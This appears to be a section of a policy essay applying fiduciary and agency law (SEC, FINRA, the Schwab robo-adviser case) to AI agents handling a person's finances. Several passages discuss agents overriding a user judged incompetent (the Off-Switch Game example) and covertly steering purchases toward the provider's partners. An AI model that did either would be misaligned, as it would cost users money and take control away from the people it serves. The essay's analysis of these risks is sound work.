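A firm can act on its interpretation of Denise's wishes only within the authority she has given it. At 30 she let the firm trade in her account without asking her first, but she still owned the money and could stop the firm at any time. By 80 she may be unable to use that power, and the firm she chose may have closed.

### How far an agreement can go

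An adviser and a client can agree on how much the adviser does, with full disclosure and the client's informed consent. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an adviser with discretionary authority over an ordinary saver's stocks and bonds has to monitor and adjust the whole portfolio, while one that runs a bond portfolio for an investment fund may only have to stay within agreed limits on credit quality and maturity.

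Even a sophisticated client cannot waive the fiduciary duty itself. A contract may not say that the adviser won't act as a fiduciary, waive all conflicts of interest at once, or waive any specific obligation under the Advisers Act. The SEC is also wary of hedge clauses, which limit an adviser's liability. It sees few if any circumstances in which an adviser could properly use one against claims that an ordinary client cannot waive, because she may read the clause and never sue, even if the contract says elsewhere that she keeps her right to bring those claims.

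Denise's firm can therefore agree to manage her retirement account and ignore her other savings, but the agreement cannot allow it to put its own profit first when managing that account.

Agency law has a similar limit. Section 8.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American case law, lets a principal consent to otherwise disloyal conduct if the agent acts in good faith, discloses the important facts and deals fairly with her. But she can consent only to a specific act, or to a type of act she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The commentary, which the SEC quotes, calls a broad advance release "not likely to be enforceable". A principal who signs one probably hasn't made an informed judgment, and the agent could later exploit her in ways she couldn't have foreseen.

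Suppose Denise, at 30, signs a term allowing the firm to "act in its own interest in any transaction". She has no way to estimate what this will cost her over fifty years. At 44, the firm asks whether it may move $10,000 of her cash into its own money market fund, which charges 0.2 percentage points more than an outside fund, or $20 a year. She may decide the convenience is worth $20, and she would be agreeing to a known cost.

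A broad permission becomes riskier with time, especially if the delegate gains new abilities. Denise might tell an AI agent to "handle my finances" when it can pay bills and compare insurance quotes. After ten years of upgrades, the agent may also be able to negotiate a loan or sell her car. Her old instruction arguably covers both, though she never considered either. A safer permission would list the kinds of action the agent may take, and each new ability would stay off until she turned it on.

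### The duty to monitor

If the contract doesn't settle how closely an adviser must monitor, the SEC looks at the length of the relationship and the type of arrangement. An adviser who writes one financial plan for a single fee is unlikely to have any duty to monitor afterward. An adviser who has an ongoing relationship with a client and collects a regular fee based on the client's assets has a relatively extensive duty, which includes checking whether the type of account is still in the client's best interest.

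The adviser and client can agree on how often the adviser will check the account, such as quarterly. The SEC regards that frequency, and whether the adviser will also check after major market events, as important facts, so the adviser must disclose them and get the client's informed consent.

The link to payment makes sense because a robo-adviser that charges 0.25% collects $250 a year on $100,000 whether or not it trades, so the client is partly paying for monitoring. The software monitors Denise's portfolio closely, perhaps checking every day whether her stocks have drifted from 80%. But when she lost her job, she needed a check on whether she should still be in the program at all.

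No rule yet extends this reasoning to AI agents in general, but it would fit them fairly well. An agent that books one trip for a client has finished its work when she gets home. If it instead carries out a standing instruction every night for $20 a month, it costs her about as much as the robo-adviser, and its provider has a similar reason to keep checking that the instruction still suits her.

### What the client can still do

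Besides the yearly contact, the safe harbor in Rule 3a-4 leaves clients with powers that distinguish a managed account from a mutual fund, because each client still owns particular securities rather than a share in a pool. According to eCFR, a client must be able to withdraw cash or securities, vote her shares and receive timely notice of every transaction, as if she held the securities outside the program. A quarterly statement must list all trades, deposits, withdrawals and fees.

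| Power | In a managed account | A counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Exclude a security, or have it sold | Rule out a shop, a person or a type of purchase |
| Withdraw | Take out cash or securities | Cut off access to cards, accounts and email |
| See | Notice of each trade and a quarterly statement | A log of every action and a summary short enough to read |
| Consult | Reach staff who know the account | Reach a person who can trace an action and reverse it |

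A client can restrict what the manager buys, which lets Tom keep out of bonds, but the rule gives the client no right to make the manager buy a particular security. The manager can still do the rest of the job under a ban, but an order to buy takes over part of it. A client who badly wants a share that the manager won't buy can withdraw some cash and buy it independently.

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) argues that a system might have reason to allow this. In the paper's model, the system is unsure how much a person would value an action, and it can take the action, do nothing, or propose it and let her decide.

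Suppose an agent is considering booking Denise a nonrefundable holiday. It estimates a 70% chance that the holiday will be worth $200 more to her than it costs, and a 30% chance that it will leave her $400 worse off.

act without asking = 0.7 × $200 − 0.3 × $400 = $20

ask first = 0.7 × $200 = $140

Asking is worth $120 more because she will refuse the bad booking. If the agent faces the same odds on a substitute brand of coffee, with $1 to gain and $2 to lose, asking is worth only 60 cents, which may not justify the interruption. This supports the proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues that providers should have to obtain consent before certain high-stakes actions, but not before every step. A limit on each purchase isn't enough, because an agent with a $500 cap could still make twenty purchases of $499. It also needs a cap on its total spending over a week or month.

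The argument depends on Denise knowing what is good for her. If her answer is right only 60% of the time, asking is worth $36. If she answers at random, it is worth $10, which is less than acting without her. An agent that maximized her expected benefit would then have a reason to stop listening to her based on its own estimate of her competence, which is a dangerous power to give a delegate. When someone's judgment fails, the law usually brings in another person instead of letting the delegate take over.

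Stopping an AI agent can also be harder than leaving a robo-adviser. Once Denise has withdrawn her money, the firm has nothing left to trade. An AI agent might have given notice on her flat but not yet signed the lease on a new one. If she stops it then, she needs to see what is unfinished and choose whether to cancel it, complete it or take it over.

Other people may not know that Denise has stopped the agent. Under agency law, a principal who ends an agent's authority can still be bound by what the agent does next, if the other party reasonably believes the authority continues. The risk is greater with software that logs in as Denise, since a landlord or shop can't tell it from her. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry short-lived, single-task credentials that the user can revoke immediately, an idea also found in the draft AI AGENT Act. The landlord could then check that the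 credential is still valid before accepting the deal.

### Incapacity and death

Traditionally, an agent's authority ended when the principal died or lost mental capacity. The reasoning was that an agent acts under the principal's control, which she could no longer exercise. This rule was hard on agents who didn't know about the death or incapacity. Under the Restatement, death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. Incapacity ends it only once the agent has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity.

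This still ends the authority when the principal needs it most. American states therefore allow a durable power of attorney, a document granting authority that continues after the principal loses capacity. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that most states have adopted in some form, a power is durable unless the document states otherwise. The power ends at the principal's death, when the executor of the estate takes over.

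Suppose Denise signs such a document at 66 and names her daughter as her agent. The daughter must follow Denise's reasonable expectations as far as she knows them, and otherwise act in Denise's best interest. She cannot make gifts from Denise's money or change who inherits an account unless the document expressly grants that power, so a general phrase such as "all financial matters" is not enough. This is the same preference for specific consent as in section 8.06, applied to the actions that are easiest to abuse.

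The robo-adviser can then take instructions from the daughter. If nobody holds a power of attorney, the family may have to ask a court to appoint a guardian or conservator, which is slow and can be expensive. In the meantime, the software will probably keep rebalancing the portfolio. Under many advisory agreements, the firm's authority lasts until someone notifies the firm of the client's death or incapacity.

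The uniform act requires the agent to be a person or an organization, so Denise couldn't appoint AI software, although her daughter could use it. And if the law treats the software as Denise's own instrument, it isn't clear that the software has any authority that could end. It has her passwords and will keep using them. A robo-adviser that rebalances for a month after a client's death does little damage, but an AI agent might renew Denise's lease, order groceries and answer letters from her friends. She should be able to choose in advance who takes control, what evidence that person needs, and which tasks stop immediately.

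### Money trouble before a diagnosis

Most mental decline can't be dated precisely. Someone may still be able to choose a meal or pay a bill but no longer be able to judge an investment, and may manage better in the morning than at night. Financial mistakes can start years before a diagnosis.

Lauren Hersch Nicholas led a 2020 study in JAMA Internal Medicine of the credit records of older Americans on Medicare. The Medical Republic's *Missed repayments may flag dementia years before diagnosis* reports that 27,302 of them developed Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. A missed payment meant failing to make the minimum payment on a credit account for at least two months in a row. People who later developed dementia missed more payments than similar people as early as six years before diagnosis. They were also more likely to have subprime credit scores, below 620, from two and a half years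 before diagnosis, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Older adults with dementia exhibit financial “symptoms” up to six years before*.

The early differences were tiny. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of those who would develop dementia missed payments, compared with 7.3% of the others, Physician's Weekly reports. In a group where 10% of people will be diagnosed six years from now, someone who misses payments would have about a 10.5% chance of being diagnosed then. The finding is useful evidence about how dementia begins, but a firm that treated a missed payment as a sign of dementia would wrongly flag many people who missed one for other reasons, such as changing banks.

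An earlier working paper, *Consumer Credit Events Before and After Dementia Diagnosis* (Nicholas and Hsu, 2019), gave more reason for hope about detection. It found that the financial behavior linked to dementia was distinct from, and more pronounced than, the behavior linked to other illnesses. Nicholas and Hsu suggested combining payment data with clinical symptoms, which would give a stronger signal than a credit record alone.

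An AI agent could go further because it sees how Denise behaves from day to day. It might notice that she has paid the same bill three times or asks every evening whether the rent has gone out. Comparing her behavior with her own habits is probably more informative than comparing it with the average customer's, though that needs testing. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that such an agent could also infer cognitive decline from data it gathered for other tasks. Denise would then have revealed her decline without choosing to, and an insurer or a seller of dubious investments would find that information valuable. She should decide while she is well whether the agent may look for signs of decline and whom it may tell.

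### Trusted contacts and temporary holds

FINRA rules give American brokers two tools for this situation. These rules bind brokers rather than investment advisers, but many robo-advisers hold clients' accounts at an affiliated broker.

The trusted contact is an adult whom the firm may call about a customer. Under FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information*, the firm must make reasonable efforts to get the contact's name when the customer opens the account, and must tell the customer in writing what it may discuss with the contact. The firm can ask about possible exploitation, the customer's health and current address, and whether anyone holds a power of attorney. The contact gets no power over the money. The customer can decline to name anyone and still open the account.

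Only 42% of investors have named a trusted contact, according to a 2024 survey in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026). Of those who haven't, 81% don't recall being asked, and 49% would be willing. If everyone willing named one, the figure would rise to about 68%. A contact can also go out of date. If Denise named her husband at 34, forgot about it and later divorced him, her firm would still call him. Brokers that must periodically update a customer's record must also make reasonable efforts to update the contact, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

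The second tool is a temporary hold on a payment or trade, under Rule 2165. The customer must be at least 65, or an adult who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect her own interests because of an impairment. The firm must also reasonably believe that someone is exploiting her financially, has done so, or is about to try. A hold initially lasts 15 business days, and the firm can extend it to 25. If the firm has reported the matter to a state authority or a court, it can add another 30, for a maximum of 55 business days, or about eleven weeks.

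FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* (2022) gives firms that follow it protection from certain other FINRA rules they might break by delaying a payment, but it does not require them to act. Someone in a supervisory, compliance or legal role must decide whether to place a hold, so a robo-adviser can use software to flag a transfer but not to make the decision.

Firms often can't finish an investigation before the hold expires. In a 2020 survey, about 53% of firms told FINRA they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. In August 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to raise the maximum hold to 145 business days, about seven months. It also asked that firms be allowed to delay a suspicious payment by any customer aged 18 or older for up to ten business days (InvestmentNews, *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*, 2026). The head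 of one industry group had objected in March to "months-long freezes" for customers who had done nothing wrong.

Mutual funds may soon have similar powers. On November 18 the Senate passed a bill that would let a fund delay a suspicious withdrawal for 15 business days, and for another 10 if it confirms exploitation. The bill then needed the president's signature (Almazora, 2026, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*). Funds that opt in would have to ask account holders to name a trusted contact.

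### A client in early decline orders a large transfer

Larry Williams, a retired IBM salesman of 86, had been a client of the brokerage Edward Jones for two decades and had about $3 million there. He asked to withdraw money to help relatives, pay $10,000 in tax, cover monthly bills and keep a reserve for emergencies. The firm asked for seven documents. He could provide six, and the firm locked him out of the account under Rule 2165. Williams said staff had alluded to his age and probable dementia. He has since begun moving his money to Merrill Lynch. Cohen (2026) describes the case in *Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze*, based largely on reporting by The Dallas Morning News.

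Edward Jones's head of senior client protection declined to discuss the case, but said that age alone would not lead the firm to review a request. He listed warning signs such as a dramatic change in withdrawals or a new person taking over the conversation. These are reasonable grounds for asking questions, but FINRA's guidance lets a firm restrict a whole account only if it has a way to let legitimate payments through, such as regular bills. Williams said he wanted some of the money for such payments.

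Now suppose Denise is 79 and in early decline. She has reset her password four times this month. She orders a transfer of $60,000 to an account she has never paid, and says the money is for her daughter's house.

A rough calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Assume that a hold would stop half of all frauds and that a genuine transfer arriving late costs the family $1,500. With p as the probability of fraud, a hold saves more than it costs if

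p × 0.5 × $60,000 > (1 − p) × $1,500

The hold is worthwhile once p exceeds about 5%. At that point, 19 of every 20 customers whom the firm delays are telling the truth, so a sensible policy will still anger many honest people. If a longer hold makes the daughter lose the house, at a cost of $10,000, p must exceed 25%. A firm can justify a few days' pause on fairly weak evidence, but it needs much better evidence for eleven weeks, let alone seven months.

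The calculation leaves out what Denise loses when strangers treat her as incompetent. FINRA acknowledges that some investors may feel the loss of autonomy from a hold outweighs the protection, but it could not estimate how large that loss is. The firm can reduce it by moving quickly. It could call Denise on a number it already has, ask what the money is for, and then call her trusted contact. If the contact is the daughter who will receive the money, the firm learns little from the call, because relatives are sometimes the exploiters. Denise would have been wiser to name a second contact.

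If the daughter and the house are real, the firm should send the money, even if the gift is bigger than an adviser would recommend. If the firm has good reason to suspect a fraudster, it can delay the payment under Rule 2165. The rule doesn't apply if Denise is confused but nobody is exploiting her. For example, she might send $60,000 to a genuine charity, forget, and send it again the next week. FINRA considered extending the rule to customers with diminished capacity who are not being exploited, but said it had received too few comments to decide. Some firms rely instead on contract terms that let them delay payments.

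An AI agent with access to Denise's email might settle the matter in a minute by finding the messages about the house, but it might just as easily find a convincing forgery. It should not have the power to refuse her permanently on its own judgment. It would be better if, when she retires at 66, she instructed the agent to hold any transfer above $5,000 to someone new for three days and to tell her sister about it during that time. Cancelling the instruction should also require a three-day wait and notice to her sister, because a fraudster could otherwise persuade Denise to switch it off first.

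### When someone else takes over

An adviser may disappear during a client's lifetime. Section 205 of the Advisers Act requires every advisory contract to bar the adviser from assigning it without the client's consent. The Act counts the sale of a controlling stake in the firm as an assignment, so consent is required even if the website and software stay the same. The rule is meant to let the client decide who manages her money.

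In practice, silence often counts as consent. The old adviser writes to its clients about the change, and anyone who doesn't object within a set period, typically 45 to 60 days, is treated as having agreed. SEC staff have accepted this method in several letters to firms. Without it, a client who never opens her mail could leave her account with no manager. But a client with dementia who doesn't read the letter would also be treated as having agreed.

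Several robo-advisers have changed hands in this way. Goldman Sachs opened Marcus Invest in 2021 and left the business in 2024. It arranged for Betterment to take over the accounts, and clients who did not opt out moved there in the middle of that year. Ellevest, which had designed its service for women, transferred its automated accounts to Betterment in 2025.

Clients usually keep their money through such a change because a custodian holds it in their names, but the advice may change. Boreiko and Massarotti found that firms can recommend very different portfolios to the same person, so a client who moves without answering new questions could end up with quite a different level of risk. If the new firm sells her old funds in a taxable account at a $20,000 gain, she owes $3,000 in tax at a 15% rate. The new firm should show her both portfolios side by side, with the tax bill, before it trades.

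Assignment law has much less to do with changes of algorithm. If a robo-adviser rewrites the program that picks Denise's portfolio but keeps the same owners, no assignment takes place, and the firm doesn't need her consent to the new program. It still owes her advice in her best interest, and the SEC expects advisers to tell clients about material information that could affect the relationship.

For an AI agent, the model matters more than who owns the provider. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that they had lost something they relied on. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. These users were mostly talking to the model, but if it had also been paying their bills, a change in its behavior could have cost them money before they noticed.

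Developers usually announce model retirements in advance, and Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice for its public models. That is about as long as an adviser waits for clients to object to an assignment. But the notice may go only to the company that built an agent on the model, so Denise might not hear about it. Asking her to approve every update would be pointless because she can't judge a model from its name. It would also let her postpone security fixes, which she should not be able to do.

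The client could judge a difference in behavior. Before switching, the provider could run the new model on the past year's decisions and compare the results with the old model's. Suppose they agree on 488 of 500 decisions, and the other 12 include a cheaper insurance policy with a much larger deductible. The client can say whether she accepts the larger deductible. The provider could also require her approval for large payments again until the new model has its own record, because she gave the earlier permission to a model whose work she had seen.

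If she dislikes the new model, she needs a practical way to leave. American brokers use a standard system to transfer accounts, so she can often move her investments to another firm without selling them. There may be no such system for an AI agent's notes on ten years of her life. She should at least be able to take with her the facts she has confirmed and their dates, her standing instructions, her spending limits and the names of the people to call.

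## Loyalty when the conflict of interest is in the algorithm

Denise can limit what her adviser does and take her money elsewhere, but she won't know to do either if the firm quietly uses its authority for its own benefit. The duty of loyalty exists for this situation. Courts developed it for people with divided interests, but in a robo-adviser the divided interest may be a single number that a manager chose before Denise opened her account.

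### What the duty of loyalty requires

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963), which concerned the publisher of an investment newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers, each paying $18 a year. Six times in 1960, the publisher bought shares in a company, recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its own shares at a profit when the price rose a few days later. Traders call this scalping. The lower courts refused to make the publisher disclose the practice because the SEC had not shown that the publisher meant to harm subscribers or that any of them had lost money.

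The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the SEC did not have to prove intent or injury, and that the publisher had to disclose the practice even if it honestly believed in its recommendations. Congress had wanted "to eliminate, or at least to expose," every conflict of interest that might bias an adviser, consciously or unconsciously. Before Congress passed the Advisers Act, one leading adviser told the SEC that he would emphasize subconscious motives.

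This reasoning carries over fairly well to software. Code has no motives, so a rule that required wrongful intent would be hard to apply to it. Under the Court's approach, a regulator can ask whether the firm earns more from some of the code's answers than from others, and whether the client knows.

Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, a firm that has a conflict cannot simply disclose that it "may" have one, or hide it in a long list of conflicts that might arise. The client must be able to understand the conflict well enough to accept or reject it, and an ordinary saver may need much more explanation than a pension fund. If the conflict is too complicated for that, the firm should eliminate it or change its practices until it can explain what remains.

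The standard for a client's consent is still fairly low. The firm does not have to check that Denise in particular understood the disclosure, and she can consent just by remaining a client. But the firm may not rely on her consent if it knows, or should know, that she did not understand. Her consent covers only the conflict, so the firm still owes her advice in her best interest.

People easily confuse disloyalty with incompetence or misalignment, because all three can look the same in an account. Suppose Denise holds 20% of her money in cash when 5% would suit her. If a programmer mistyped the figure, the firm was incompetent. If the firm set the software to keep the balance steady, and it did so by holding extra cash, the system was misaligned, because a steady balance was a poor substitute for what Denise wanted. If the firm chose 20% because its own bank profits from the cash, the firm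 was disloyal. In that case the software is working as its designers intended, so better engineering would not help her.

### Schwab's cash allocations

Something similar happened at Charles Schwab, one of the largest US brokers. Its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee. Each portfolio held between 6% and 29.4% of the client's money in cash, according to the SEC's order. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients in its disclosures that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, and that the service would seek "optimal return[s]". Schwab also advertised the service as having neither advisory nor hidden fees, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

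Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out. The group kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the lower interest it paid clients. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

A firm can work backward from the income it wants to a portfolio. As a share of the client's account, its income from the cash is

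income = cash share × (rate the bank earns − rate the bank pays)

Suppose the bank earns 3% on clients' cash and pays them 1%. To earn as much as a rival that openly charges 0.25% a year, the firm needs a cash share of 0.25 / 2, or 12.5%. On an account of $100,000, a 6% cash share brings in $120 a year and a 29.4% share brings in $588. These interest rates are invented, but the formula shows how a firm can earn as much from the cash share as from a fee, without the amount appearing on any list of fees.

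Schwab's own analyses showed that the cash would make clients less money under most market conditions for the same amount of risk, according to the SEC's press release. The SEC's order is narrower, referring to conditions in which assets such as equities outperform cash. Cash helps when stocks fall, but someone saving for retirement over thirty years is counting on stocks to rise, and Schwab didn't tell her what holding the cash could cost her.

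In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the findings. The payment consisted of a $135 million civil penalty and about $52 million in disgorgement (giving up profits from the violation) and interest. The subsidiaries also had to hire an independent consultant to review the robo-adviser's disclosures and marketing.

The charges were about misleading clients, and the settlement did not require Schwab to hold less cash. According to the SEC's summary, the two advisory subsidiaries violated section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, among other provisions. Courts require only negligence for that section, so the SEC again did not have to prove that anyone meant to harm clients. Six days before the SEC's order, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action that clients had brought over the same product, ThinkAdvisor (2022)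 reported.

An auditor who checked only the trades could have missed the problem, because rebalancing software is supposed to keep an account's cash at its target. The conflict of interest was in the target. Advisers in the 1930s might have suspected it sooner. The SEC's report to Congress included a professional code under which an adviser's pay should consist "exclusively of direct charges to clients", which would make a free adviser a warning sign.

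### What the cash costs over 30 years

Take a client who invests $100,000, adds nothing and pays no tax. The rest of her portfolio earns 6% a year, the bank pays 1% on her cash, and the software keeps the cash share, s, constant. Then

balance after 30 years = $100,000 × (1.06 − 0.05 × s)^30

With no cash, she ends up with about $574,000. The table shows how far she falls short of that. The last column shows how much of the shortfall she would have avoided by keeping the same cash in a money market fund paying 3%.

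| Cash share | Lost return per year | Shortfall after 30 years | Part due to the bank's low rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.30% | $47,000 | $18,000 |
| 15% | 0.75% | $110,000 | $41,000 |
| 29.4% | 1.47% | $197,000 | $69,000 |

The full shortfall overstates the harm, because an account with more cash also swings less, and some clients want that. The last column is closer to a hidden fee, since a money market fund is nearly as safe as a bank deposit. It corresponds to between 0.12% and 0.59% of the account each year. (Short-term interest rates were well below 3% for most of the period in the Schwab case, so the gap was probably smaller then.)

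A client with 29.4% in cash has presumably chosen a cautious portfolio, and her other investments would earn less than 6%. If they earn 4%, her shortfall is $73,000, but $47,000 of it still comes from the low interest rate on her cash. This way of charging takes the most from people who asked for safety, because at a given gap in interest rates, a client with 29.4% in cash pays almost five times as much as one with 6% in cash.

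### Disclosing a conflict or removing it

Disclosure lets clients accept a conflict of interest if they find the price acceptable. Suppose Schwab had written to clients: "We keep 12.5% of your money in cash because our bank profits from it. On $100,000, this costs you about $250 a year compared with a money market fund." Some clients would have left. Others would have decided that the service was still cheaper than a human adviser, and they would have been entitled to make that choice.

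Disclosure works less well when the firm doesn't know what the conflict has done. For example, a firm might test two versions of its home screen on clients every week and keep whichever brings in more revenue. After a hundred tests, the screen may push clients toward the firm's own funds, or toward trading too often, although nobody at the firm decided that it should. The firm can't accurately disclose that effect if nobody has measured it.

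In July 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to propose rules on such conflicts, Powell (2023) reported. Brokers and advisers would have had to eliminate conflicts of interest or neutralize their effect whenever they used a "covered technology" in an interaction with an investor, and to adopt written policies for doing so (Tang and Schmieder, *SEC Proposes Rules to Address Conflicts of Interests*, 2023). The SEC was concerned about technology that places the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Proposes New Rules Targeting Use of Predictive Data Analytics*. A firm might neutralize a conflict by taking its own revenue out of the formula that ranks funds for clients.

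*SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, by the industry law firm Dechert, describes a shift away from the traditional disclosure-based approach, along with extensive testing and governance requirements. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, complained of broad and prescriptive compliance burdens, as quoted in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Critics also said the definition of covered technology was broad enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet. Commissioner Mark Uyeda (2023), who refused to support the proposal, objected to the idea that a vague reference in a proposal gives the public enough notice of whatever final rule follows.

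The complaint that the rule was too broad seems fair for mechanical tools such as a retirement calculator, which would have needed paperwork even if it earned the firm nothing. A narrower rule could have answered this complaint by covering only software whose output affects what the firm earns. Such a rule would still have covered Schwab's cash target, which needed no predictive analytics.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with thirteen others, according to Proskauer. Gamba and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to industry opposition, though the Commission's leadership had also changed by then. Any future rule would need a new proposal, under the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025).

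Under the 2019 interpretation, which remains in force, firms should already eliminate or reduce any conflict they cannot explain to an ordinary client. The proposal would have made eliminating conflicts the starting point. Under the present approach, a firm first judges whether its own disclosure is good enough, and it may not learn that it was wrong until an examiner reviews it.

### The agentic loyalty problem

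The same conflict arises when AI agents shop for people. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 from one seller and $450 from another, but pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the second seller. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

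Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem and distinguish it from alignment in general. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The agent in the example was helpful and did no obvious harm, but it gave away some of the user's benefit from the purchase. The usual picture of alignment includes the user and the system but not the company that runs the system and has its own interest in the sale.

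That company has an easy way to steer the agent. It can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's request and that the user normally does not see. In OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, a public description of how its models should behave, instructions from the platform and the developer ranked above the user's. One example in it had a shop's assistant decline to discuss a competitor's product. This is unobjectionable in an assistant that works for the shop, but the same instruction would be disloyal in an agent that shops for the buyer. (OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation.)

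A conflict of interest need not involve money. Riedl and Desai also describe an agent that buys a phonograph from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller opposes animal cruelty, a value the agent picked up in training. Many users would be happy to pay a little more for that, but the agent spent the user's money without asking.

A simple formula shows how steering for profit would tend to look. Suppose the agent ranks its options by

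score = value to the user + k × commission to the company

where k is the weight on the company's income. A perfectly loyal agent has a k of zero. If the item is worth $500 to the user, she gains $75 by paying $425 and $50 by paying $450. If the dearer seller pays a commission of $30, the agent chooses it only when 30k is greater than 25, so k must be above 0.83. But if the prices differ by only $2, a k of 0.07 is enough.

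A slightly disloyal agent would therefore rarely make an outrageous choice. It would tip close decisions, where the user is least likely to notice. If it costs her $2 on each of 200 purchases a year, she loses $400 a year and would struggle to prove any single case. Much like the firm that tests its home screen, a company that keeps adjusting its agent and retains the versions that earn more will end up with a positive k, even if nobody writes k into the code.

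Recommender systems offer some evidence that this happens. Gamba and colleagues cite an audit that found that Amazon's recommendations favored its own private-label products over comparable ones from other sellers.

### Making developers and deployers fiduciaries

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the developer that trains the model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. These companies would have to get consent before certain high-stakes actions and disclose referral fees and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent. They could not let the agent steer users toward the companies' own products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They would also need informed consent to use what the agent learns for advertising, training models, or anything else besides carrying out the user's instructions. Agency law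 already treats a lawyer who trades stocks on a client's information as disloyal, even if the client loses nothing.

Disclosure alone would help an agent's user less than it helps a robo-adviser's client. Denise can look up how much cash her robo-adviser account holds, but she cannot see which hotels an agent considered and rejected. If she has let the agent accept terms and conditions for her, the disclosure of its conflicts could also go only to the agent.

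Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon as their main example. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys goods from other websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of an agent called Alexa for Shopping, which uses the shopper's purchase history. They argue from Amazon's incentives and do not show that the agent steers anyone. Amazon gains if shoppers stay in its app and buy from its advertisers, and it does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

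Individual lawsuits would do little about this, because users cannot see the steering and each loses only a small amount. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act on behalf of all users. Its AI cases so far have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as a company's claims about its "AI lawyer". No case has yet tested whether an agent's hidden bias toward its maker's products counts as unfair.

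Senator Mark Warner proposed a more direct route in June 2026 with his draft AI AGENT Act. Companies that provide agents would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of trusted providers that meet basic privacy and security standards. The act would also prohibit behavior that benefits the provider "to the detriment of the user". In August 2026 it was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects in the Senate. Genasci Smith and colleagues identify a gap in the draft, which would have a federal standards agency develop verifiable credentials for agents but would not require registered providers to use them.

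The word "detriment" may matter more than that gap. Suppose two shops both charge $425, and the agent buys from the one that pays its provider $30 for the sale. Denise can't point to a loss, although the shop might have charged her less without the commission. A ban on acting to her detriment might not cover this payment. Traditional agency law would, because an agent may not use its position to obtain a material benefit for itself unless the principal agrees. The traditional rule is also easier to enforce, because an investigator has to find the payment but not work out what Denise would have bought without it.

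### Shareholders and users

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against such duties in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), which answered a proposal to treat companies such as Facebook as fiduciaries for their users' data. A company's directors already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. If the company earns its money by holding users' attention and selling advertisements, loyalty to users would conflict with loyalty to shareholders every day. Khan and Pozen expected that courts would have to either disrupt the business model or weaken the duty. They also worried that a weak duty would make the companies look trustworthy and reduce the pressure for stronger measures, such as antitrust enforcement.

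Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that health care and finance already face this conflict. Companies with shareholders provide medical treatment and manage savings, and duties to patients and clients sometimes override duties to shareholders. Directors' duties to shareholders also do not permit the company to break the law, so if a statute requires loyalty to users, directors who comply with it do not breach those duties.

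The proposed duty is also narrower than the one Khan and Pozen criticized. Genasci Smith and colleagues model it on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An employer that manages a pension plan must be loyal to the plan's members when it picks their investments, but not when it negotiates their wages. Likewise, an agent's provider would owe Denise loyalty when the agent books her hotel, but could still charge any price for a subscription.

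Some companies accept limited duties of loyalty that no statute requires. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) describes software companies that contract to act as confidential agents of the law firms they serve. Their reason is commercial. Since the 1961 case *Kovel*, American courts have allowed attorney-client privilege to cover outsiders who work as a lawyer's agents, so a law firm may be unable to use a service that refuses the role.

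Consumers have no such leverage. Greenwood reviewed the terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the companies accepted a duty of loyalty in their consumer terms. Paying for a premium plan did not generally change this. Greenwood suggests that a company building an agent on one of these models could still promise loyalty in its own contract and sell the promise as a feature. That might suit Denise if she knows to look for it. It would not protect people who choose the free agent, who are probably the most likely to face a conflict of interest.

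The Schwab case supports both sides. Its advisory subsidiaries were fiduciaries throughout, yet they still offered the product and misdescribed it for more than three years. But their fiduciary duty also gave the SEC grounds to recover money for clients. The reply based on regulated professions therefore depends on having a regulator that can inspect the firm, which AI agents mostly lack.

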